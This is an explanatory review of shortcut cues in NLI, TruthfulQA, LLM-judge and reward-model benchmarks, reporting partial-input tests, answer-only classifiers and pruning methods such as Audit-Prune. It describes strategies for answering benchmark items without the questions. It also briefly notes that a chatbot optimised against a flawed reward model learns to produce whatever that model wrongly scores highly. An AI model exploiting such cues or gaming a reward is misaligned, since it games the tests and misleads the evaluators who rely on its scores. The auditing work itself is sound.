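| Result | About the dataset | About a full-input model |
|---|---|---|
| A partial-input model beats the baseline | The visible part helps predict the answer, through artifacts, real-world regularities or memory | It could use the same information |
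| A partial-input model scores at chance | That model found no usable cue in that part; cues across both parts remain possible | Nothing |
| The full model gives the new right answer after an edit to the context | The wording does not fix the answer | The context outweighed the wording, by inference or by a cue across both parts |
| The full model keeps its old answer after the edit | Nothing, unless people also disagree about the new label | The wording won, or the model misread the new context |
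| The full model does better on easy than on hard hypotheses with an empty premise | The wording helps predict the labels | It has learned the cues and falls back on them |
| A trace names a shallow cue | The item may need rewriting | The cue may explain the answer; changing the item can confirm it |

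## Do current language models still rely on these cues in inference tasks?

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on thousands of items from the same dataset as their test items. A general language model usually gets only an instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples, so it has much less chance to learn a dataset's cues from the prompt. It may already have learned them in pretraining, since SNLI and MultiNLI have been online for years and may be in its training data. Results for fine-tuned classifiers therefore may not hold for prompted models.

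### Where models stand

MultiNLI was once among the most popular tests of language models, and the developers of BERT and T5 claimed record scores on it, but it later disappeared from the announcements of new models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) report in *Lost in Inference* that, among the papers introducing large language models, only GPT-3's gave an NLI score, which was low. To find out whether NLI benchmarks were still useful, they tested six base models (models without instruction training) from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

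Most scores were poor without examples in the prompt, which may be one reason developers lost interest in these benchmarks. A single example improved the scores a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. With examples, larger models beat smaller ones on every benchmark except αNLI, the two-choice test of explanations built on the ART data. There, Llama 3.1 was already close to its best score of about 85% with 70 billion parameters. None of the six models exceeded 70% on ANLI, whose writers looked for hypotheses that fooled strong models.

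MultiNLI had less room for improvement. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in all of them. For example, one premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The official label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people. The errors they print come from ChaosNLI, which contains only disputed items, so clear mistakes by the model may be more common in the rest of MultiNLI.

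The newest scores come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight language models in November 2026, with fine-tuned RoBERTa models for comparison. RTE is an older dataset with two labels. The ANLI column shows the average over ANLI's three rounds. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
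| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

On MultiNLI, the best general models score about the same as a small classifier from 2019, partly because some labels are disputed. Grok 4.7, for example, scored 98.2% on new MultiNLI-style items whose labels a human reader had confirmed, although those items were also easier. The models' scores still differ clearly on ANLI.

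The table lacks the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *SEA-NLI* includes two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both have F1 scores of about 90% on its normal items and between 75% and 82% on its hard ones. Errors on the hard items often come from missing cultural knowledge, such as the fact that a Golden Pillow is a kind of durian.

Smaller prompted models can still score well below fine-tuned ones. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), Gemma 2 9B reached 80.9% on MultiNLI, about 10 points below DeBERTa and 11 below T5.

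### Adding misleading words

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models using prompts, without first training them on NLI. One test added a statement such as "and green is not red" to MultiNLI hypotheses. The statement is always true, so it should not change the label, but it contains "not", a word typical of contradictions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Asking it to reason step by step helped only a little, as its accuracy still fell from 81.3% to 58.3%.

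The negation probably accounts for only part of this drop in accuracy. Adding repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, to 67.4%. A careful reader might also call the longer hypothesis neutral, because the premise contains nothing about colours.

Another test used hypotheses that repeat part of the premise word for word. For example, "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" contains "the professor recommended the bankers" but does not entail it. GPT-4 accepted 96% of the true entailments and rejected 73.5% of the false ones. Gemini-Pro accepted 89% and rejected only 49%, so it often treated the repetition as proof. Both models are old, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones make the same mistakes.

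### Deleting the nouns

For models of 2026, nearly all the evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. They deleted every noun from both sentences, which leaves many items that people cannot label, and measured how much of each model's lead over chance survived. If s is accuracy and c is chance, the share kept is

R = 100 × (s without nouns − c) / (s with nouns − c)

Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% on MultiNLI, which means that it still labeled about 68% of the items correctly.

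Deleting words also biases models towards a single label. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items and kept only 22% of its lead, measured by raw accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each label's average score across all items before choosing the highest-scoring label. With this correction, DeepSeek kept 49% of its lead.

RoBERTa and the seven language models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference on MultiNLI, where OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

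Memorisation of the originals does not appear to explain why the models recognised damaged MultiNLI items. The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, and found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and 72% of those in ANLI's first round. Yet the models' performance fell more on ANLI's first round than on MultiNLI. Within each dataset, performance fell at least as much on items whose premises were in the training data as on the rest.

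They also trained a hypothesis-only classifier and used it to divide MultiNLI into easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done in 2018. When nouns were removed, Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models lost 2.0 to 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not" and "never", they lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items. We would expect this if the models were using those words. But the other five models didn't show this pattern, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were removed.

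The strongest evidence comes from new items. Their premises are from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote 168 hypotheses in the style of MultiNLI's workers and 148 that avoided the best-known cues. These are the shares of the lead over chance that each model kept, in percent:

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
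|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, every model kept more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style items. But there are so few items that the difference between any two of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, and only three of the eight differences exceed it. All the models saw the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reversal in the last two columns is larger, but the cue-free hypotheses are longer and probably have more nouns and verbs left.

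A comparison within the MultiNLI-style items avoids some of these problems. When the nouns were removed, the models' scores fell 11 to 28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier labeled correctly than on the others. The difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. So current models do use the cues when other information is missing.

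The models don't depend on the cues, however. With nothing deleted, all eight got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right. When the nouns were deleted from those items, the models kept 37% to 57% of their lead, so much of the remaining lead must come from something other than the familiar cues. Verbs alone can reveal a contradiction, for instance if one sentence has "sleeping" and the other has "running".

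### Common verbs and rare verbs

Some cues depend on both sentences, such as how common the verbs in the hypothesis are compared with those in the premise. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) measures how often these verbs appear in ordinary text. In MultiNLI, the verbs in entailed hypotheses are slightly more common than those in their premises (72.7 against 69.3 on the paper's scale), while the verbs in other hypotheses are slightly less common (65.8 against 69.1). The pattern is much stronger in Levy/Holt, a test set of short statements with one verb each, where the verbs in entailed hypotheses are more than twice as common as those in their premises.

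This is partly how entailment works. Someone who whispers to a friend also talks to the friend, and "talk" is both more general and more common than "whisper". In WordNet, a database of such word relations, the more general verbs were on average about three times as common as the specific ones. The pattern has exceptions, such as "bought", which entails "acquired" even though "acquired" is probably the rarer word.

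Cheng and colleagues divided Levy/Holt into pairs that follow the pattern and pairs that reverse it. A rule that looked only at verb frequency would have an AUC of 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. They tested four models before and after fine-tuning them on a set of logically valid inferences about made-up facts, in which the frequency pattern is very strong. The AUCs, in percent, were:

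| Model | Follows pattern, before | Reverses pattern, before | Follows pattern, after | Reverses pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All four models did better where the pattern held, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning widened the gap, almost entirely by raising scores where the pattern held. Scores on reversed pairs moved less than three points up or down, which doesn't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning also made the models worse at inferences in the other direction.

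Both hypotheses in a two-choice pair share a premise, so the premise's verb no longer matters. The cue becomes a preference for the choice with the more common verb, which a model that sees only the choices can also use. No one has tested how strong this preference is in 2026 models.

### A premise that says nothing

The experiment with uninformative premises in *Don't Learn, Ground* can be easy to over-interpret because it included both a fine-tuned classifier, RoBERTa, and GPT-4o, which was only prompted. With the original SNLI premises, RoBERTa got 98.9% of 276 easy hypotheses and 83.1% of 285 hard ones right, while GPT-4o got 96.3% and 85.6%. GPT-4o's smaller gap could mean that it relied less on the cues, but some of the hard items may be harder for other reasons. Its accuracy on neutral sentences fell by 20 points, and people also disagree about many of those.

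The researchers then replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa's answers matched the original labels for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses and 28.1% of the hard ones, a gap of 23 points. GPT-4o judged the hypotheses against pictures that an image generator made from the sentence, rather than against the sentence itself. It matched 45.5% of the easy labels and 37.0% of the hard ones. These figures aren't comparable with RoBERTa's because a picture always shows something in particular, so the 23-point gap is evidence only about RoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier.

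### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models now write many of the datasets that people used to write, and their text also contains cues to the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions given to SNLI's workers, along with a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses without the premises. It labeled 86% to 96% of new model-written hypotheses correctly, compared with 72% of human-written ones.

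The models repeated themselves far more than the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses did. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool." The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in the training set of GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions. About a third of GPT-4's contradictions involve swimming, whereas "sleeping" appears in only about 3% of the contradictions in the matching part of SNLI. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI's.

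Some of the models' habits match those of SNLI's workers. BERT trained on the workers' hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, compared with 72% of those in SNLI itself. The instructions that the models and workers shared may have contributed to this. Their example of an entailment begins with "There are", and "There" became a strong sign of entailment in the models' sentences.

Proebsting and Poliak also checked 300 pairs from each model and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels but 84% of Mistral's. On Mistral's data, a classifier that did not see the premise matched the intended label at least as often as the two researchers, who did see it.

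These three models date from 2023, but GPT-5.2 also left cues when it wrote the items for *SEA-NLI*. In a pilot, the dataset's makers found that common words were associated with particular labels. They then told GPT-5.2 to avoid those words, as well as simple negations and words like "might". They also told it to keep the lengths of each premise's hypotheses within four words of each other. Before filtering, a rule that labels the longest hypothesis "entailment", the middle one "contradiction" and the shortest "neutral" still had an F1 of 51%. Entailments in SNLI tend to be short, so a classifier trained on its human-written sentences would not have learned this cue.

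### Is prompting without the premise as strong a test as training?

*SEA-NLI* filtered out items that a bag-of-words classifier or DeBERTa could label correctly. It then prompted two models, Gemma 3 27B and a version of it adapted to Southeast Asian languages, without showing them the premises. The models had F1 scores of 21% to 29%. These scores can't be compared directly with Proebsting and Poliak's result, though the two appear opposite, because the tests measure different things.

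BERT had learned from more than 130,000 labeled hypotheses which words went with which label in each dataset. The prompted models had seen no labels from *SEA-NLI*, so they could use only cues they already knew. They may also have answered "neutral" most of the time. If the three labels are equally common, always answering "neutral" gives an F1 of 50% for that label and 0% for the other two, an average of 16.7%. Answering "neutral" most of the time could therefore produce scores in the low twenties.

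*SEA-NLI* reports a length cue that these models missed. After filtering, the length rule still had an F1 of 39% on the normal items and 54% on the hard ones, while the prompted models scored about 21% and 24% on the same English sentences. *SEA-NLI* attributes part of the 54% to a surplus of entailments among the hard items, but the labels of the normal items are balanced, so a surplus doesn't explain the 39%.

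The filter can also push scores below chance. An item stayed in the dataset only if both classifiers got it wrong, which favours hypotheses whose wording suggests the wrong label. A model that relied on such wording would do worse than guessing, as RoBERTa did on SNLI's hard hypotheses, so a score below chance doesn't rule out strong cues. A direct test for cues could train a simple classifier on the hypotheses from nine tenths of the premises, test it on the rest, and repeat this for each tenth.

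Training a classifier is better for finding wording that is peculiar to one dataset, but prompting a language model can reveal that general knowledge is enough to answer the questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine with passages of evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline, but prompted language models kept 64% to 89% of their lead over chance without the evidence, measured by AUC, probably because they already knew many of the answers. On MultiNLI, they kept 26% to 51% without the premise. Using AUC also helps because a constant preference for "neutral" doesn't lower it.

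### Not enough information

Fact checking uses much the same three labels as NLI. A system classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it, or being insufficient to do either. Dataset makers have to produce insufficient evidence for the third label, and the easiest ways to do so leave a cue in that evidence.

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The versions differed only in the evidence given for claims labeled "not enough information". In one it was a fixed placeholder, in another an unrelated passage, and in others a related passage that did not settle the claim.

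DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, trained on the placeholder version, all had an F1 of 1.000 for the "not enough information" label on new placeholder items. On related passages, their F1 was 0.000 in all five training runs because they never chose that label. The placeholder is an extreme case, chosen to make the cue obvious. Training DeBERTa on unrelated passages is more realistic, but it also worked badly. The model recognised only 22% of 54 related passages that people had confirmed were insufficient, and mostly answered that they supported the claim. Training on a mixture of all the versions raised this to 92%.

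A claim-only classifier, the counterpart of a hypothesis-only one, would miss this cue, since the placeholder is in the evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B. With prompting alone, it recognised 96% of the 54 insufficient passages, partly because it called passages insufficient too often. It recognised 1% after fine-tuning on placeholder items and 86% after fine-tuning on the mixture. The model began relying on this shortcut only after learning it from the training data. The study is from 2026, but the model is older and was the only general model the researchers fine-tuned. They had planned to include Llama 3.1 8B, but its answers depended too much on the order of the labels.

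## Does offering only two answers remove shortcuts?

Offering only two answers removes the shortcuts that come from comparing wrong answers with each other. It doesn't remove differences in wording between right and wrong answers, and a model given both answers together may rely more on those differences. TruthfulQA is a useful test case because its makers replaced its multiple-choice questions with two-choice ones in 2025, and other researchers then looked for the cues that remained.

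### The odd one out

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA*, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. They found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, possibly because larger models are better at reproducing what people write, including their mistakes.

The original task was to answer in free text. To help graders, each question came with several correct and incorrect reference answers, many of them paraphrases of each other. A multiple-choice version called MC1 reused this material, combining one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. Paraphrases help a grader, but in a multiple-choice question they give the answer away. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja describe two strategies that work without the question:

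- **Eliminate answers that imply each other.** Only one answer can be correct. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong.
- **Pick the odd one out.** One question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. Five of the six answers involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love with yourself. The sixth, that nothing happens, is correct.

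Turner labeled 256 questions by hand and calculated that choosing whichever strategy left fewer options would give 79.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for guessing. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the strategies without seeing the questions, it got 66.6%. The 66.6% figure is safer to rely on because Alex Cloud pointed out a logical flaw in the first strategy that affects some of the hand labels.

Neither strategy works unless the model sees the answers together. The original scoring method for MC1 calculated the probability of each answer separately and took the highest, so a model could not compare the answers with one another. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the problem arose when people began showing models all the options at once. Their new version has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, so there is no odd one out. They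 chose the incorrect answers by hand to express the misconception, and kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length where possible.

Lin, Chua and Evans also argue that models had made little use of the odd-one-out strategy. They reason that if the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher on the multiple-choice version, but nearly all models scored higher with two choices. This is weak evidence, because a guess is also more likely to be right with two choices. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It will score 80% with two choices and 68% with five. If it could use the odd-one-out strategy to narrow five options to two before guessing, its five-choice score would rise to 80%, which is still no higher than its two-choice score.

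### Training on the answers alone

Chandak and colleagues tested the new version by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer without being shown the question. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half. The model got 83% of the two-choice TruthfulQA questions right. They ran the same test on other benchmarks, with these results in percent. The last column shows the model's gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain.

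| Benchmark | Guessing | Choices only | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two choices | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |

The source of the wrong choices matters more than the number of choices. MMLU has four choices per question and MMLU-Pro has up to ten, but the trained model found the right answer more easily in MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong choices.

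GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected to reduce the success of models prompted with the choices alone. However, a model trained on the choices did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so filtering out the shortcuts available to prompted models had left others that a model could learn through training.

Shortcuts do not explain all of the 83% score on TruthfulQA. "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false whatever the question is, so a model can use factual knowledge to reject it. Models can also infer the question from the answers, which is why *BenchMarker* classed so few of its choices-only successes on TruthfulQA as shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues' result shows that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones, but not whether it uses style or knowledge to do so.

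One remedy is to stop showing choices. In *answer matching*, a model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. In a test on mathematics problems that a program can grade, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with the program, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice scores had an agreement of only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right choice for problems they could not solve without seeing the choices.

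Answer matching would bring TruthfulQA close to its original free-text format. It suits questions specific enough to have one answer or a short list of answers. It cannot replace the recast NLI pairs, because that task is to compare two given sentences.

### Six features of an answer

To find out how much style alone gives away, Namjoo and colleagues used a classifier that knows nothing about the world. It receives six numbers for each answer:

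- whether the answer begins with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- the proportion of hedges, such as "probably" or "might"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the proportion of its words that are different from each other

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Namjoo and colleagues tested it with cross-validation. They divided the 790 questions into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They kept both answers to a question in the same part because the two often share wording and length, and the classifier could otherwise train on one and be tested on the other.

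The classifier labeled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. It labels each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so the 68.9% is not a pairwise accuracy. Namjoo and colleagues also compare it with the top model's 66.9% on a public leaderboard in May 2026, but that leaderboard is a poor guide to the best models. Lin, Chua and Evans had already judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was close to human performance on the two-choice questions.

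Most of the signal is negation. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. About 25% of correct answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of incorrect ones. A rule that picks the answer beginning with a negation, and guesses if both or neither do, would therefore have a pairwise accuracy of

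50% + (25% − 6%) / 2 = 59.5%

This is not necessarily a flaw in the writing, because the questions are about misconceptions, and the right reply to a misconception is often "no" or "nothing happens". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a test of truthfulness in general should not leak so much information this way. Both points hold, and which matters more depends on what the score is for. If the aim is to see whether a model repeats these particular myths, a denial is the correct answer. But a model that denies every surprising claim would also do well, without knowing which claims are false. To distinguish it from a model that does know, the benchmark would need more questions where the surprising claim is true.

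### The same audit on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks. These are some of the AUCs:

| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two choices | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| ANLI | 0.559 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |
| RTE | 0.500 |

HaluEval QA pairs accurate answers with invented ones, and almost all of its leakage comes from length. The invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. Without the features for length and regularity, the AUC falls to 0.544. The flaw also affects HaluBench, another benchmark, which copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval. MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with answers invented by a language model, has a more mixed set of cues. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 there, while all six features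 together give 0.821.

For the NLI datasets, the classifier uses only the hypothesis. The item counts suggest that Namjoo and colleagues left out the neutral sentences and compared entailments with contradictions, which are probably the easiest to separate. Even so, MultiNLI's score of 0.641 is modest. It is higher than SNLI's 0.591, although ordinary hypothesis-only classifiers do better on SNLI. The order is probably reversed here because many of SNLI's cues are content words, such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", which none of the six features measures.

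PIQA shows how much such an audit can miss. Its AUC of 0.509 is barely above chance, yet Branco and colleagues' RoBERTa model got 73.5% right when trained on the answer choices alone. So although a high AUC is good evidence of a cue, a low one is weak evidence against cues that the six features do not cover.

### Removing the worst pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then tried to repair TruthfulQA by deleting pairs. Their method, Audit-Prune, scores each pair by how strongly it reinforces the pattern that the classifier uses. For pair i and feature f, let

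Δzᵢ,f = (value for the correct answer − value for the incorrect answer) / σ_f

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the feature, so that differences in length and in negation are on the same scale. Let Δz̄_f be the average of these differences over all remaining pairs, and β_f the classifier's weight for the feature. The pair's score is

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δzᵢ,f| · 1[ Δzᵢ,f · Δz̄_f > 0 ]

The last term is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average difference, and 0 otherwise. For example, correct answers tend to contain more negations and be slightly longer. If a pair's correct answer has one more negation but is two words shorter, the difference in negations adds to the pair's score, but the difference in length does not.

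The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit the classifier to the remaining pairs and calculate b for each pair.
2. Delete the pair with the highest b.
3. Repeat until the cross-validated AUC is at or below a chosen target, here 0.53.
4. Go back through the deleted pairs and restore any that keep the AUC at or below the target, until no more can return.

On TruthfulQA, this left 387 pairs after the third step and restored 89 of the others, bringing the total to 476. AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%.

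The scores had to be recalculated after every deletion. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated them only once and deleted pairs in the order those scores gave, the AUC never fell below 0.583. This is probably because deleting the items that contain a cue turns that cue into one for the other labels, a problem Gururangan and colleagues had noticed in SNLI.

Namjoo and colleagues also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older filter that deletes examples that a group of simple classifiers can predict from a neural network's representation of the text. With 476 pairs left, AFLite's selection still had an AUC of 0.603. The comparison favors Audit-Prune, because the audit measures the same six features that Audit-Prune was built to balance. A better test would train a language model on the choices alone, as Chandak and colleagues did, and measure how far below 83% it scores on the 476 pairs.

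The deletions also change what the benchmark covers. Namjoo and colleagues describe them as broad, and all 37 categories keep at least one pair, but only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general "Misconceptions" category. "Nothing happens" is most often the right answer in questions about superstitions, so the method has probably deleted some fair questions along with the cue. The ranking of 14 older open models stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.915 between the full and pruned versions. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full version, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set.

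The best evidence that pruning helps comes from training on the pruned pairs. Namjoo and colleagues used a language model to write 131 new pairs with the usual style reversed, so that the true answer is a short, plain statement and the false one is longer, hedged and full of negations. In one pair, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They then trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer in only 27% of the new pairs when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and in 45% when trained on the pruned version. The one based on SmolLM2 rose from 43% to 63%. Five of the nine improved significantly, and none changed significantly on 131 pairs with natural wording.

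Several of these classifiers had therefore learned from full TruthfulQA to associate a negative style with truth. It is harder to tell how strong the association was, because the reversed sentences are oddly phrased, and the phrasing may have caused errors as well as the style. A model that checked the rewriting flagged 40 of 111 false answers as no longer making quite the same claim as the plain version. Namjoo and colleagues kept these answers and checked the truth of every pair themselves.

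### Judging two answers side by side

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers together and picks the better one. Alternatively, it can score each answer separately. Shortcuts may affect pairwise judging more, because a small difference in tone could decide the comparison, whereas two separate scores can be equal.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compared the two methods on two sets of answers with human verdicts. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from chatbots. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but does not follow it. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched people's:

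| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

On the adversarial pairs, all four judges did better when they scored each answer separately than when they saw both together, and GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it saw both. But the advantage of separate scoring shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. If that trend has continued, the advantage may have vanished in the much stronger models of 2026.

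On ordinary answers, pairwise judging was 5 to 17 points better than separate scoring. The scale may explain part of this gap, because separate whole-number scores often tie, and a tie counts as an error whenever people preferred one answer.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that a judge wrote before choosing the wrong adversarial answer. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with that answer but chose it anyway. They therefore tried a mixed method, PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer alone and then compares the two using both analyses. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR stayed within about three points of pairwise judging.

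### How often a change of tone changes the verdict

In Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, the pairs came from MT-Bench and the judges were four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a different tone, with instructions to leave its facts and even its errors unchanged, and asked the judge again. On average, the verdict changed in this percentage of cases:

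| Change to the losing answer | Separate scores | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0 | 35.5 |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3 | 35.2 |
| More polite and agreeable | 9.7 | 34.9 |

Larger judges were no more resistant. With the assertive rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B changed its pairwise verdict most often, in 42.5% of cases, and Qwen2.5 72B least often, in 25.5%. The second row does not isolate the effect of length, because the rewriting instructions asked for dense, expert language and did not mention length.

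The three rows are similar, so any rewriting might overturn a close verdict, whatever the new tone. A plain paraphrase would be the natural control. MT-Bench also has no objectively right answers, so some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements.

A second experiment avoids the latter problem. Tripathi and colleagues gave each question three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, so that a program could check whether an answer complied. When both answers complied fully, scoring them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing them in pairs declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. These judges mostly chose the answer with the more striking style.

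The frequent ties suggest that the 9% partly reflects insensitivity, since a judge that gives nearly everything the same score is hard to sway. But insensitivity can't fully explain it, because separate scoring also distinguished compliant answers from non-compliant ones. When the researchers made the non-compliant answer more assertive, the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed, while that of pairwise judging fell sharply, especially when the answer had broken only one or two of the three instructions.

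The judges in these experiments read both answers at once. Li and colleagues' BERT scored each hypothesis separately, so side-by-side reading can't have affected their 2019 results, but it may affect a language model prompted with a recast NLI pair.

### Preference pairs with a giveaway format

The recast pairs most closely resemble the preference pairs that developers use to train and test reward models. Each preference pair has a prompt with a better and a worse answer, just as a recast pair has a premise with two ranked hypotheses, and training usually uses the same Bradley–Terry loss. A cue in preference pairs does more damage than one in a benchmark, because a chatbot trained to earn a high score from a reward model learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

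RewardBench was for a time the standard test of reward models, and the best ones exceed 95% on it. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in all of its mathematics pairs, the correct response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect response puts it under the heading "# Answer". A model could therefore get every such pair right by choosing the boxed answer, without doing any arithmetic. One pair, for example, is about a triangle with angles of 14° and 90°. The correct response has 76 in a box, and the incorrect one has 90 under the heading.

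To see whether reward models used the cue, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and kept the mathematics the same. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied only on the format would have scored 0%, so the reward models also used the content. But in up to a quarter of the pairs, swapping the formats changed the result.

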